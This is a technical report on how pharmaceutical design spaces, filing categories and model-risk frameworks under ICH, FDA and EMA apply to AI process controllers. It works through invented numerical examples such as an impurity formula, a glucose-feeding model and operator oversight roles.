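Suppose the company wants to change its permanent target from 64°C for six hours to 68°C for five. The formula predicts 0.16% impurity at both settings, and the new one would shorten each batch by an hour. Both settings are well inside the design space. ICH's rule has no time limit, so the company can keep the new target indefinitely without a filing. It must still revise its master production instructions and have the quality unit approve the change.

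That follows from the written rule, but the answer is less certain if the application also lists 64°C as a setpoint without saying whether the value is binding, because an assessor could reasonably read it as a separate commitment. To avoid this problem, the ICH working group suggested that the application clearly identify the proposed design space, and that a statement of the regulatory outcome the company expects would also help. In that statement, the company could say that its setpoints are current targets and may move anywhere in the design space.

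Without a design space, US and European regulators would treat the same change very differently. According to Van Buskirk and colleagues, it would need prior approval in the United States. In Europe, it might qualify as Type IA, because the Commission's conditions for a minor change to a chemical ingredient's process concern the result more than the settings. The impurity profile must not get worse, the synthetic route and specifications must stay the same, and the change must not be a response to a quality problem. For a biological ingredient, the conditions exclude any change to a manufacturing parameter, even a non-critical one. A design space would therefore save a European maker of biological medicines more paperwork than it would save a maker of simple chemicals.

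A move to a part of the design space where the company has never made a commercial batch needs no filing either, because the ICH rule makes no exception for such areas. However, the working group gave these moves as an example of a residual risk that the application should identify, along with a plan for managing it. The extra monitoring that EMA and FDA expect for unverified areas also applies. In Europe, a company that skipped this monitoring would depart from the verification protocol in its own application.

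Neither agency has said what happens if the monitoring goes badly, but the general rules suggest an answer. Suppose the first batches at 70°C show that the coefficient in the production tank is 0.010 instead of 0.008. To keep predicted impurity at or below 0.30%, (T − 60)(t − 4) can be no more than 20, so part of the approved region would exceed that limit. The company should stop using that part at once, because GMP does not allow it to make bad product even at approved settings. It should then file the smaller region, which in Europe appears to be a Type IB variation. This may seem heavy for a change that only adds caution, and the Q12 blending example is more lenient. There, tightening a particle size range needs only a low notification, while widening it needs a moderate one.

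### One listed range and no design space

Many applications list a proven acceptable range for each parameter without claiming a design space. Regulators still accept such ranges, and a company that relies on them can make some changes without a filing. If its application gives a proven range of 60–70°C at six hours, the company can raise the temperature from 64 to 67°C while keeping the time at six hours. The approved terms already allow this change, so the company does not rely on the no-filing rule for design spaces.

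The application does not cover moving both parameters away from their targets together, because the company proved each range with the other parameter at its target. At 68°C for seven hours, for example, each setting is within its listed range, and the formula predicts 0.29% impurity, just under the limit. The batch would probably pass, but the combination would still be outside the approval. The written definitions support this conclusion, although neither agency has applied it to software. It matters for software because a predictive controller is most useful when it can offset a change in one setting with a change in another. To keep the controller within the approval, the company would need to do more than limit it to the listed ranges. It would need to let the controller move only one parameter at a time, with the other at its target, or apply for a design space.

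### A new raw-material supplier

A change of supplier has its own reporting category, even if the process stays within the design space and the boundary does not move. Under the Commission's list, adding a new manufacturing site for a starting material can be Type IA if the ingredient is neither biological nor sterile, the specifications and test methods are identical to the approved ones, and the change raises no new viral or similar safety question. The company supplies comparative results for at least two batches and can notify the regulator up to 12 months after the change. For a biological ingredient, a new site that may significantly affect the finished product is Type II.

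A change in the light category can still have a large effect on the design space. Suppose the new material meets the old specification but contains a residue that nobody tests for and that doubles the coefficient in the formula to 0.016. At 64°C for six hours, the residue raises impurity from 0.16% to 0.23%, which still passes. At 70°C for 6.5 hours, on the approved boundary, it raises impurity from 0.30% to 0.50%. The company could report the new supplier correctly, operate inside its approved space, and still make a failing batch.

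The ICH working group advises that when a company changes its equipment, process or raw-material suppliers, a risk review can show whether it needs more studies to verify that the design space still applies. The group does not specify a particular test. If the residue were one of the variables in the design space, the company could adjust temperature and time to suit each delivery without filing those adjustments. A delivery with more residue than the design space allows would be outside it, however well the controller compensated.

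### Installing an AI controller

The most difficult case arises when a company replaces a fixed recipe or a simple control rule with an AI controller programmed to stay within the design space. The written rules do not make clear whether the company must report the installation. The Commission's entries on process changes and in-process controls do not mention AI. In its 2023 discussion paper, FDA acknowledged that it may be hard to determine when an AI model counts as an established condition, and what criteria should decide whether a company must notify the agency of changes to the model. FDA asked for comments but set no policy. The rest of this subsection is therefore inferred from more general rules.

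The case for handling the software's installation internally, without a filing, is strongest when the application defines the design space and leaves the company free to choose settings within it. An engineer could already change the temperature within that space every morning without a filing. If software picks the same temperature, the process runs under the same conditions and the approved description is still accurate. The company would validate the software and put the change through its quality system, and an inspector could examine both.

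Many applications will describe more than the design space itself. The ICH working group advised applicants to show that their control strategy keeps the process within the boundary, whether through ranges, formulas or feedback controls. So the application may well state that the company heats the mixture at 64°C for six hours, or that it stops heating when a spectrometer reads 0.25% impurity. Replacing either method with an AI controller makes that statement false, even if every batch stays inside the design space. The rule that exempts movement within the design space from filing probably doesn't also exempt replacing a registered method of keeping the process there.

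A company could also cite Q8, which allows periodic maintenance of a design space's mathematical model within the quality system, provided the space is unchanged. This allowance is more relevant to later updates than to a first installation, because maintenance implies that the model is already in use and that the regulator has had a chance to assess it.

If the company has to file, the category is uncertain. In Europe, it could argue that the change is a minor process change, Type IA, because the impurity profile and specifications stay the same. That argument would be hard to defend for a learned controller with no production record, since the company would notify the regulator only after relying on the controller. Type IB is a more natural starting point for a change that is not on the list, and Type II is appropriate if the controller could significantly affect quality. The company can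 also ask for a formal recommendation on how to classify an unforeseen variation, which can lead to a new entry on the list. In the United States, the company would have to judge the change's potential for harm and choose either one of the supplements or the annual report, unless it has already agreed a category for that established condition.

This judgement should depend heavily on how the controller affects the other controls. If the company keeps its spectrometer and final laboratory test, these should catch a poor adjustment by the controller. If it drops an in-process test because a soft sensor now predicts the result, it has made a second change. Under the Commission's list, replacing an in-process control together with its test method is Type IB, and deleting a test is Type II if this may significantly affect overall quality. The ICH working group classed models used for feedforward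 or feedback control as typically medium or high impact. For a medium-impact controller, the application could contain the same kind of information as for a design space model and explain how the rest of the control strategy compensates for the model's uncertainty. A company could use this as a template for its filing, whichever filing category applies.

In Europe, a company that starts without a design space can classify its changes more easily, but the procedure is slower. It would need a Type II variation to introduce the space. If it submits the controller in the same group of changes, the whole group follows the Type II procedure, so the company would gain little by arguing that the controller alone belongs in a lower category.

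The performance-based approach in the Q12 example may suit AI controllers better than any of these routes, at least in the United States. The company would make the measured output binding, and could then ask FDA to agree that changes to individual settings need no report. FDA would rely less on how the controller chooses settings and more on an instrument that checks the results. The company would still have to show that the instrument is reliable. It would also be sensible for the company to ask FDA whether the controller itself is an established condition, since the freedom to change settings may not extend to the software that chooses them.

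The company that installs the controller may not be the one that must report it. Many medicine makers buy their active ingredient from a supplier that keeps its process details in a confidential file with FDA, called a drug master file. In its draft guidance, FDA makes the medicine's applicant responsible for reporting changes to established conditions and advises the applicant to share the relevant conditions with the supplier. Without that information, a supplier could reasonably treat its new controller as an internal improvement and put its customer in breach of an approval.

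## Does staying inside the approved range guarantee quality?

A company can move its process inside a design space without a filing, so it may seem that software could safely make those moves without supervision. The argument runs as follows:

1. Every combination of settings inside the design space gives acceptable quality.
2. The controller never takes the process outside the design space.
3. Only the settings matter, not the path the process took to reach them.
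4. Therefore, no adjustment inside the design space can harm the product.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true, and Q8 gives the argument some support. In the text FDA publishes, ICH expects operating within a design space to result in a product of the defined quality.

FDA asks for more than a controller that stays within limits. FDA's *Considerations for Complying With 21 CFR 211.110* (2025), a draft guidance on in-process controls for finished medicines, describes when minor adjustments typically need no further approval from the quality unit. As under Q7, the quality unit must have approved the limits in advance, and the company must be able to justify them scientifically. The quality unit must also review the production data before it accepts or rejects the batch. That review would be largely unnecessary if staying within limits guaranteed quality.

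### Is every point inside acceptable?

A company establishes its design space using particular materials and equipment at a particular scale. The ICH advice that EMA published in 2012 suggests that applicants list the parameters they held constant during their experiments, explain how a change of scale affects them, and provide any evidence that variation in raw materials would alter the predictions. Assurance of quality therefore depends on conditions that a controller may not measure, such as an untested residue in a new supplier's material.

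Some of the region may also be untried at production scale. EMA and FDA recognise that verification there can fail, and that a failure may reveal a problem with the design space. In Europe, if batches in a new area meet their limits but come close to the edge of failure, the company should consider validating the process again in that area.

Production data do not always show whether staying inside the approved range guarantees quality. For one impurity in the growth hormone process, the model built by Zahel and colleagues predicted that 9.1% of batches would exceed the limit, while a curve fitted to nine full-scale batches gave a failure rate of zero. The small-scale experiments may not have reflected full-scale production, or the nine batches may have passed by chance. Even if the true failure rate were 9.1%, nine batches in a row would pass about 42% of the time.

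A company can keep verifying the approved range during production if it monitors every batch, compares the results with the process model's predictions, and stops using any part of the range that performs badly. This works well when the target settings change slowly, because the company can collect several batches at one setting before trying the next. It works less well when a controller chooses new settings for every batch. After 50 batches, the company might have one result at each of 50 settings, and would need the process model to combine them, even though the batches were supposed to test that model.

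### Can the process leave the region unnoticed?

A controller can easily be programmed to reject any setpoint outside the design space, but it is harder to make sure that the process is really at the conditions its instruments show. Suppose the company with the invented impurity formula has registered the stricter boundary, where (T − 60)(t − 4) can be at most 18.8. Its controller is set to hold the mixture at 68°C for 6.35 hours, exactly on that boundary, but the thermometer reads two degrees low. The mixture is really at 70°C, which raises the value of the formula to 23.5 and the chance of failing the impurity test from 5% to about 35%. The batch record shows no deviation, and no alarm that relies on the same thermometer will sound.

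In answers that EMA published in 2025, ICH tells applicants to propose alternative testing or monitoring for when an instrument stops working, and it expects companies to manage the breakdown as a deviation. A drifting thermometer is harder to deal with because its readings remain plausible.

Software that relies on a process model instead of a direct measurement has a similar weakness. FDA's draft gives the example of a model that assumes uniform mixing. If powder builds up on the mixer walls, mixing may no longer be uniform, but the model cannot detect this. FDA wrote that it knew of no process model whose assumptions had been shown to stay valid throughout routine production and that also let the manufacturer detect when an assumption fails. It concluded that a control strategy based solely on current process models would not satisfy its rule on in-process controls. The company would have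 to pair the model with testing or monitoring.

Some companies want FDA to let them rely more on models. Bristol Myers Squibb commented that a plan for maintaining the model or verifying its assumptions could provide the necessary assurance, according to the trade magazine PharmTech (2025). But the company also suggested measuring the tablets to support that plan, which partly concedes FDA's point. Regulators have few cases to draw on. FDA staff counted at least 15 approved applications that used such models between 2012 and 2025, from only eight companies (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA review details use of manufacturing process models in drug applications*).

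Even with perfect instruments, ordinary variation can take a process outside the approved region. According to the ICH advice published by EMA, this risk could be higher near the edges of a design space. If the temperature fluctuates evenly around a target on the boundary, the process will be outside the approved region about half the time.

An independent measurement is the best answer to these problems. A second thermometer would probably reveal the two-degree error, and a spectrometer that measured the impurity directly could catch several kinds of error. The company can also set the target far enough from the boundary to allow for variation and measurement error.

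### Does the path matter?

Most published design spaces come from experiments at fixed settings, analysed with a statistical model that does not include time. In *Working within the Design Space*, von Stosch, Schenkendorf and colleagues (2020) pointed out that moving through a design space is dynamic, and questioned whether these static methods suffice for it.

The heated tank from the start of this report shows how the order of adjustments can affect quality. Suppose a controller runs the four-hour reaction at 57°C for three hours and 69°C for one hour, an average of 60°C. If the hot hour comes first, the rate equations predict 0.18% impurity, which is within the 0.2% limit. If the hot hour comes last, they predict 0.21%, and the batch fails. Both batches use up the same share of starting material, but the impurity forms from the drug, and the tank contains more drug at the end of the reaction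 than at the beginning. A design space that listed only average temperature and total time would not distinguish between the two batches.

The path between two batch targets can also leave the approved region. On the looser boundary of the other invented process, where (T − 60)(t − 4) can be at most 25, both 70°C for 6.5 hours and 66.25°C for eight hours are allowed. The midpoint, about 68.1°C for 7.25 hours, has a predicted impurity of 0.31% and is outside the region. A controller that moved its target in a straight line between these settings over several batches would make some of those batches outside the approved region. The software can easily prevent this by checking each intermediate target before using it.

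Brief disturbances are harder to handle because their effects appear later and further down the line. A study of continuous manufacturing, *Using Residence Time Distributions (RTDs) to Address the Traceability of Raw Materials*, simulated a tablet line running at 30 kilograms an hour. The powder normally contained 6% drug, and the simulation added a pulse of extra drug, as might happen if a lump broke off a feeder. A 0.25-gram pulse left all the tablets below the 7.5% limit, but a one-gram pulse pushed some above it. The affected tablets came out of the press 500 to 600 seconds after the pulse.

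A sudden feeder adjustment would move down such a line in much the same way. If a controller measured only the finished tablets and adjusted the feeder every minute, it would make about eight more adjustments before the first one affected its measurements. The usual safeguard is to detect or predict the affected material and divert it from the line. *Continuous Manufacturing of Small Molecule Solid Oral Dosage Forms* recommends diversion when the adjustments the control strategy allows cannot accommodate a disturbance.

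Living cells respond more slowly. *Direct Consideration of Process History During Intensified Design of Experiments Planning* (Kienzle, Junghans and colleagues, 2025) describes "memory effects" in mammalian cell cultures, where earlier settings change how the cells respond to later ones. For example, a lower temperature may help cells that have finished growing rapidly but hold back cells that are still multiplying. Earlier work cited in the paper found that hamster cells, which many companies use to make antibodies, need three to four days to adapt to mild changes in settings. A controller that changed the temperature every day would be acting on cells still adapting to earlier changes.

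An adjustment in one step can also affect later steps. In the growth hormone model, lowering the pH setpoint of the first purification column by 10% cut the predicted share of final batches failing for one impurity from 7% to about 3%. Zahel and colleagues cautioned that a company would need to check the effect on the other quality attributes before making the change. A controller that measured only the output of its own column could not make that check.

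Von Stosch and colleagues assume a robust process, in which temporary deviations within the design space will not necessarily change quality significantly, and they do not conclude that movement inside the space is generally dangerous. If a brief deviation does change the outcome completely, they argue, the process is usually operating close to a point where its behaviour changes sharply, and would vary too much from batch to batch to count as robust. They also think that a model of how the process changes over time could justify a larger usable region than static experiments do, so a company that studies untested paths may gain more freedom to adjust.

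### Why an optimiser differs from an operator

An operator usually keeps the process near a familiar target unless there is a reason to move it. An optimiser is a program that compares many permitted settings and selects the one with the best score for yield, speed or cost. If a hotter or longer reaction always gives a higher yield, the permitted setting with the highest yield is at the edge of the approved range.

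The table compares the company's usual target with targets on its two possible boundaries. As before, impurity varies between batches around the predicted value with a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points, and the limit is 0.30%. The last column shows what happens if the true coefficient in the production tank is 0.010 instead of 0.008.

| Target | Predicted impurity | Batches that fail | Batches that fail if the coefficient is 0.010 |
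|---|---|---|---|
| 64°C for 6 hours | 0.16% | Fewer than 0.01% | Fewer than 0.01% |
| Boundary at 18.8 | 0.25% | 5% | 35% |
| Boundary at 25 | 0.30% | 50% | 95% |

The error in the coefficient has little effect on quality at the usual target but a large effect at the boundary targets. The choice of boundary also matters much more for an optimiser than for someone who rarely chooses settings near the boundary. If a company picked settings at random from the whole region, about 2.3% of batches would fail with the boundary at 25, and about 0.2% with the boundary at 18.8. If an optimiser always chose settings on the boundary, batches would fail at the far higher rates in the table. How well a design space assures quality therefore depends partly on how the company chooses settings within it.

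The best setting can be inside the range rather than at its edge. Overgaard, Papadakis and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic design spaces from small DoEs*, studied a reaction that attaches a side chain to a peptide, with limits on impurities and overall purity. The settings with the highest yield were inside the largest rectangular operating window they could fit in the design space. But a window centred on those settings had an area of about 1.8 pH units × °C, compared with 4.6 for the largest window. Moving the target by only about 0.1 pH units and one degree to reach the highest yield left less room for error.

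Optimisation also tends to select settings where the model's predictions are too favourable. Suppose 20 settings all give a true average of 0.24% impurity, and a learned model's predictions for them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02 percentage points. An operator who picks a setting for some unrelated reason gets a prediction that is right on average. If a program picks the setting with the lowest predicted impurity, that prediction will average about 0.20%. With 100 settings to choose from, it will average about 0.19%, even though the model is no less accurate. In a real process, neighbouring settings usually have similar errors, which makes the effect smaller.

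A company can reduce both problems by changing what the optimiser searches for. In Pharma Manufacturing, Peterson suggested that an optimiser could in theory search for the settings most likely to meet every specification, which would generally move the process away from the boundary. An optimiser can also keep a margin that grows with its uncertainty. *Model-Based Optimisation and Control Strategy for the Primary Drying Phase* describes a freeze-drying experiment in which the optimiser searched for the fastest drying rate that kept the product below a critical temperature. When a disturbance made its temperature estimate less certain, it chose more conservative settings.

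Adjustment can also make the process safer. A fixed recipe can fail when the raw material changes, as the acid residue showed, and a controller that measures the residue can compensate for it. If such corrections halved the scatter in the table to 0.015 percentage points, the failure rate at the 18.8 boundary would fall from 5% to about 0.05%. At the boundary of 25, it would still be 50%, because the average batch would be exactly at the limit. Better control is therefore a strong argument for automated adjustment, but only if the company does not use up the whole gain by moving its target closer to the limit.

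### Biological products after an automated move

A laboratory can usually confirm the structure of a simple chemical drug and measure its main impurities. A batch of antibody, however, is a mixture of molecules that differ slightly, for example in the sugars attached to them. Routine tests cover only some of these differences, so manufacturers also rely on keeping the process consistent. The ICH advice published by EMA recommends extra emphasis on process controls when a company cannot fully characterise a product or readily measure some of its attributes. An automated adjustment changes the process conditions that manufacturers were relying on in place of those measurements.

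When a maker of a biological product moves to an unverified part of its design space, European regulators expect evidence that the product's quality attributes are comparable before and after the move. In the appendix on European expectations in its joint document with FDA, EMA suggests that the company could propose sets of tests and acceptance criteria and choose among them according to the type of change and its risk. This is manageable for a single planned move, but a controller that adjusts every batch differently leaves no clear "before" and "after". The company would probably have to compare new batches with a fixed reference group of earlier ones.

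In its 2023 discussion paper, FDA acknowledged that companies may need clarity on how to establish comparability after an AI model changes manufacturing conditions, especially for biological products. It noted that many products regulated by its biologics centre have either limited manufacturing experience or undefined critical quality attributes. A controller cannot protect an attribute that nobody has identified, so a controller set to maximise antibody concentration does not account for unmeasured attributes, which may change as a side effect. Kienzle and colleagues note that testing product quality repeatedly during a run can be very costly or infeasible, so adding more measurements is not always practical.

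Fixed settings do not guarantee a consistent biological product either, because cells and raw materials vary between batches. A controller that corrects for this variation could make the product more uniform, at least in the attributes the company measures. To support the claim that other attributes are also more uniform, the company could run a wider set of laboratory tests on batches made under the most extreme conditions the controller is allowed to use. Because past conditions affect how cells respond, those batches would need to include the largest and fastest sequences of adjustments as well as the highest and lowest settings.

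## Recommending and executing: how the model's role sets its risk

A company can use the same process model in several ways. It can display the model's output on a screen, have an operator approve each change the model suggests, or connect the model directly to a pump. A wrong output can do more damage in some of these arrangements than in others, so regulators expect different amounts of evidence.

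### Five roles

The table lists the possible roles in order of increasing independence.

| Role | How a change reaches the process | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | The model displays a value or trend, and staff run the process on other information | Nothing changes |
| Recommending | The model proposes an adjustment, and a person approves or rejects it | Nothing changes |
| Acting unless a person objects | The model announces an adjustment and makes it after a fixed delay | The adjustment goes ahead |
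| Executing under supervision | The model makes adjustments while a person watches and can step in | The adjustment goes ahead |
| Executing unattended | The model makes adjustments with nobody watching | The adjustment goes ahead |

The last column shows whether the model recommends or executes changes. A model recommends a change if a person must approve it before the process is adjusted, and executes a change if it goes ahead without anyone approving that particular adjustment. Manufacturers often call recommending "open loop" and executing "closed loop".

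The Quality Innovation Group (QIG) at EMA uses a slightly different scale. Its *Preliminary QIG Considerations regarding Pharmaceutical Process Models* (2024) distinguishes between descriptive models, which simulate experiments, predictive models, which monitor the process using real data, and prescriptive models, which adjust the process in real time. A model that recommends changes fits none of these categories exactly, because it does more than monitor the process but does not adjust it.

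### Cases near the line

Suppose an operator has approved each of a model's last 500 suggestions, usually within seconds. The model is still only recommending, because no adjustment is made without the operator's approval. But that approval may add no protection. If one suggestion in 100 is harmful and the operator catches nine out of ten of those, a harmful change reaches the process once in every 1,000 suggestions. If the operator catches none, it happens once in every 100, as it would if the model ran the equipment itself. The 500 approvals don't show which is happening, since the model may have been right every time. A company should not count the review as a safeguard until it has shown that its reviewers reject bad suggestions.

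A suggestion that takes effect after ten minutes unless somebody cancels it is a form of execution. The batch record would look the same whether the operator agreed with the suggestion, was busy or never saw it. The delay protects the product only if someone is present and has enough time and information to check it.

A model that sends setpoints straight to an ordinary temperature controller is executing changes, although a company might describe it as advisory because it never moves a valve. The controller will hold whatever setpoint it receives, whether 64°C or 68°C. The model is recommending if an operator reads the suggested setpoint and types it in. The controller still moves the valve hundreds of times without approval, but the adjustment that needs approval is the setpoint change the model chose.

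The same reasoning applies to plans. If an operator approves a feeding schedule for the next 24 hours and the pump follows it, the model is recommending. If the model can revise that schedule without further approval, it is executing. It is still executing if the quality unit approved the controller and its limits in advance, because nobody reviews the individual adjustments.

### One glucose model in five roles

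Cells in a bioreactor consume glucose. If its concentration leaves the target range, this can harm the cells and the quality of the product, according to *An examination of process models and model risk frameworks for pharmaceutical manufacturing* (O’Connor, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024). Raman spectroscopy can measure glucose while the culture is running. The instrument shines a laser into the liquid and records how the molecules shift the wavelength of the scattered light. Many substances contribute to the spectrum, so the manufacturer trains a model on samples with known glucose levels and uses it to convert each new spectrum into a glucose concentration.

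A hypothetical 1,000-litre culture consumes 150 grams of glucose an hour. A pump replaces it by adding half a litre an hour of a solution containing 300 grams per litre. The target is 4 grams of glucose per litre of culture, the approved range is 2 to 6, and the laboratory tests a sample at 8 a.m. each day. At 6 p.m. a film forms on the probe, and the model starts to read 2.5 grams per litre too low, so the screen shows 1.5 while the true value is still 4.

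If the model only displays a trend, staff continue to set the pump from the laboratory results, and the culture stays at 4. If the model can recommend changes, it proposes running the pump at its maximum of 2 litres an hour until the reading recovers. A careful operator would notice that the cells use only 0.15 grams per litre each hour, so a real fall of this size would take nearly 17 hours even with the pump off. The operator could then reject the proposal and ask for a sample. If the model acts unless someone objects within 15 minutes, the operator has until 6.15 p.m. to make the same check.

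If the model drives the pump, the true concentration starts to rise at about 0.45 grams per litre an hour. A supervisor has nearly four and a half hours to notice that the pump is running at its maximum before the culture leaves the approved range. If nobody is watching, the concentration passes the upper limit of 6 grams per litre at about 10.30 p.m. and levels off at 6.5 about an hour later. The screen shows a steady 4 for most of the night, and the culture has been out of range for nine and a half hours when the laboratory takes its morning sample.

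Giving the model more independence can also protect the culture. Suppose instead that the probe works and the cells double their glucose consumption at 6 p.m. If the pump stays at its old rate, glucose falls below 2 grams per litre at about 7.20 a.m., before the morning sample. A model that controls the pump would correct this overnight, whereas one that only recommends changes would need somebody there to approve the change.

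### From impact classes to a grid

The ICH working group that advised on design spaces also sorted models into three classes by their impact on product quality. O'Connor and colleagues summarise the scheme. Models for process design or development can be low impact. Models for monitoring are typically medium, because the company has other checks, such as release tests. Models that predict a quality attribute for release are generally high, because they can be a significant indicator of quality. Models for feedforward or feedback control are typically medium or high, so the glucose model would probably be at least medium once it controls the pump.

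O'Connor and colleagues call this a one-dimensional approach because the class depends only on how much the model influences decisions about quality. They compare it with V&V 40, a 2018 verification and validation standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Verification checks that the software solves the model's equations correctly, and validation checks how well the model represents the real process.

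Under V&V 40, a company first describes the context of use, meaning what the model does and what other data bear on the same question. It then rates model influence, which is how much the model contributes to a decision compared with the other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how serious the outcome of a wrong decision could be. Model risk rises with both ratings, and the higher the risk, the more validation the company should do.

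The second axis can change a model's risk rating. O'Connor and colleagues imagine two near-infrared models that check whether a powder is evenly mixed. One is for a high-dose drug with little risk of uneven tablets, and the other is for a low-dose drug where that risk is high. Both models have the same influence, but the first might be low risk and the second medium risk.

The engineers' society wrote the standard for physics-based models of medical devices, so it does not fit machine learning perfectly. A reviewer can examine a physics-based model's assumptions in its equations, but a learned model's assumptions are contained in its training data, so the company has to justify the data as well.

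### Four cases on the grid

O'Connor and colleagues, who work at FDA, EMA and the French and Dutch medicines agencies, applied the grid to four hypothetical cases. Their ratings are personal views, not agency policy.

| Model and use | Influence | Consequence | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-infrared model measures drug content in tablets, for release and for diverting bad tablets | High | High | High |
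| Flow model predicts drug content on a continuous line and directs diversion, with near-infrared checks | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Machine learning predicts product concentration in a bioreactor a day ahead | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Machine learning links measurements of cell therapies to patient outcomes, to identify critical quality attributes | Low | Low to medium | Low |

The bioreactor case is the closest to recommending. An algorithm selects among five types of machine learning model and predicts the next day's product concentration from measurements such as cell density, glucose and temperature. The prediction gives operators time to act if the batch is going wrong, but they decide what to do. Laboratory measurements later confirm the prediction. O'Connor and colleagues add that the consequence could be higher for a product whose critical attributes are sensitive to how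 the process runs.

None of the four models determines a setpoint, so the cases give no direct risk rating for an AI controller. But they show that a model's risk depends on more than how much control it has over the equipment. The near-infrared model never adjusts the process, yet it has the highest rating because the company releases tablets based on its readings. A controller could be less risky than the near-infrared model if an independent test would catch the controller's errors.

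### FDA's seven steps

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance, builds on the ideas in V&V 40. It covers AI that produces information to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, including the decisions manufacturers make to comply with GMP. It does not cover uses such as allocating resources, provided they have no effect on quality. For the glucose pump, its seven steps might look like this:

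1. State the question, such as "How fast should the pump feed the culture?"
2. Define the context of use. The model sets the pump every ten minutes, between zero and 2 litres an hour, and the laboratory measures glucose once a day.
3. Rate the model risk from influence and consequence.
4. Plan how to establish that the model is credible for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
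7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

FDA illustrates the third step with a camera system that checks the volume in every vial of an injectable drug. The wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But the company also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch, so the model's influence is low, and the overall risk is medium.

FDA tells companies to rate the consequence without regard to how they use the model. If the glucose model controls the pump instead of only displaying its output, its influence therefore increases but the consequence stays the same. O'Connor and colleagues separated the two ratings less strictly. In their bioreactor case, they rated the consequence low partly because of later laboratory tests, and in the continuous-line case they counted the near-infrared check in both ratings. A company that copied their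 method could count the same test twice. Under FDA's draft, the bioreactor model might get a higher rating.

The plan in the fourth step describes the model, its training and its data, with more detail when the risk is higher. The company then tests the finished model on data not used in development, for example from different batches, and reports performance with confidence intervals. If a person is involved in the decision, FDA expects the company to evaluate how the person and the AI perform together, not just the model alone. Someone who approves every suggestion should do badly in this test if some of the suggestions are bad.

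If the model turns out to be inadequate, the company can test it more rigorously, add training data, add controls, choose another type of model, or restrict or abandon the proposed use. It can also reduce the model's influence by basing the decision partly on other evidence. For example, a glucose model that is not good enough to control the pump may still be good enough to recommend a feed rate to an operator. Human approval reduces the model's influence only if the operator has evidence besides the model's reading, such as a recent laboratory result or knowledge of how fast the cells can consume glucose.

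*FDA official offers tips on leveraging AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Tina Kiang, who directs the division responsible for regulations and guidance in FDA's quality office, told a conference in January 2026 that "ultimately, decisions are made by people". Kiang seems to have been talking about responsibility, not about who must approve each adjustment, although taken literally the statement would rule out letting AI execute changes. Kiang also said that the quality unit controls how a company uses AI and its output. The unit could do that by approving a controller and its limits beforehand.

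The guidance was still a draft in June 2026, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* web page, and FDA does not appear to have finalised it since. *FDA Guidance Plans for 2026* lists a separate document on AI quality considerations in manufacturing, but FDA is not bound to publish it. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the departures of FDA's commissioner and chief AI officer had raised doubts about the agency's AI plans. The acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority.

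### Europe's three risk levels

EMA's group also considers a model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision, but it links the result directly to what the company must file. Under EMA's considerations, a company should account for how often it makes other measurements, how well the model performs, and how critical the manufacturing step and the predicted attribute are. The medicine also matters because, for example, an error in dose is more serious when an effective dose is close to a harmful one.

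| Risk | Examples | What the application contains |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Process development; a digital twin (a simulation of the process) that runs alongside production without affecting it | A brief description of the model and its purpose |
| Medium | A model that tracks material along a continuous line, combined with near-infrared process control | A detailed description, the assumptions, the type of data and a summary of validation |
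| High | The same kind of tracking model without a related in-process measurement; a model that supports real time release | All of the above, plus a full validation report with data sets, acceptance criteria and the conditions in which the model works |

The tracking model moves from medium to high risk when the company removes the independent measurement, even if the model is unchanged. None of the examples clearly involves a model that chooses settings during production, but by analogy, the glucose pump might be medium risk if the company keeps its daily laboratory measurement and release tests, and high risk if the Raman reading becomes the main assurance of quality.

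EMA's *3rd Listen and Learn Focus Group (LLFG) meeting report* (2024) describes a June 2024 meeting where companies applied these levels to their own models. GSK presented a digital twin for freeze-drying and rated its uses separately. Monitoring the process would be low impact. Predictive control would be medium impact if the company kept its standard release tests, and high impact if it relied on the model instead of those tests to assure quality. GSK also suggested that predictive control would work better if companies registered a region of safe conditions instead of a fixed list of setpoints.

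Roche's case was closer to recommending within an approved range. Its machine learning model predicts the level of certain antibody variants, so the company can increase the yield of a cell culture while keeping the variants within specification. A qualified supervisor oversees any decision based on the model. An automated system keeps the process within its registered range, and laboratory tests determine whether the company can release the batch. Roche rated the model low risk.

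EMA reported this rating without endorsing it. Under the group's published examples, a model that predicts a critical quality attribute is medium risk even when the company also has process measurements and release tests. Roche had initially classed these variants as critical. Roche could reply that its model changes neither the registered range nor the release tests. That is a good reason to accept less evidence for the model than for a controller, but the registered range is only a partial safeguard if the model tends to recommend settings near the edge of that range.

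EMA's considerations are also unfinished. Its *3-year rolling work plan for the Quality Innovation Group (QIG)*, published in December 2025, listed them among documents to finalise in 2025 or 2026. The group's web page, *Quality Innovation Group*, lists process models as a continuing topic for 2026 but does not mention a revised version of the considerations.

### What industry objected to

Companies worried that they would have to register models that do not affect the process. EFPIA's *Submission of comments on 'Preliminary QIG Considerations regarding Pharmaceutical Process Models'* said that companies generally manage monitoring-only models in their quality systems without registering them. It asked EMA to create a "no risk" category or to state that some models need no filing. ISPE (2024) similarly argued that describing low-impact models in an application should be optional.

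EMA's group largely accepted the point about monitoring. According to EMA, the group said at the June 2024 meeting that it expects no information in the application about models that companies use only for internal monitoring and that play no part in decisions affecting the material or its release. The glucose display would qualify for this exemption as long as staff used other information to set the pump. If operators routinely increase the feed when the trend falls, the model is affecting the process and the exemption no longer applies, even though the software hasn't changed. The group still expected a brief description of other low-risk models.

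The medium category caused more disagreement. EFPIA objected to putting detailed maintenance and verification plans in the application, because a company might then have to file a variation whenever it changed an internal procedure. It said that similar requirements had already slowed the adoption of near-infrared spectroscopy and design spaces. EMA replied that it did not intend to increase the burden, and that most of the information about a medium-risk model belongs in the application's process development sections. That placement should help companies, since EMA does not generally treat development data as binding.

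EFPIA also argued that a model is inherently low risk if the company tests the finished product for the attributes the model affects. This is reasonable for a well-stirred tank, where one sample can represent the whole batch, but less convincing for tablets. If a controller's mistake affects 1% of the tablets in a batch, a random sample of 30 has about a 74% chance of containing none of them. Final testing also protects biological products less well, since routine tests miss some of their attributes. Even a perfect final test cannot fix a bad batch, which matters if patients are waiting for it.

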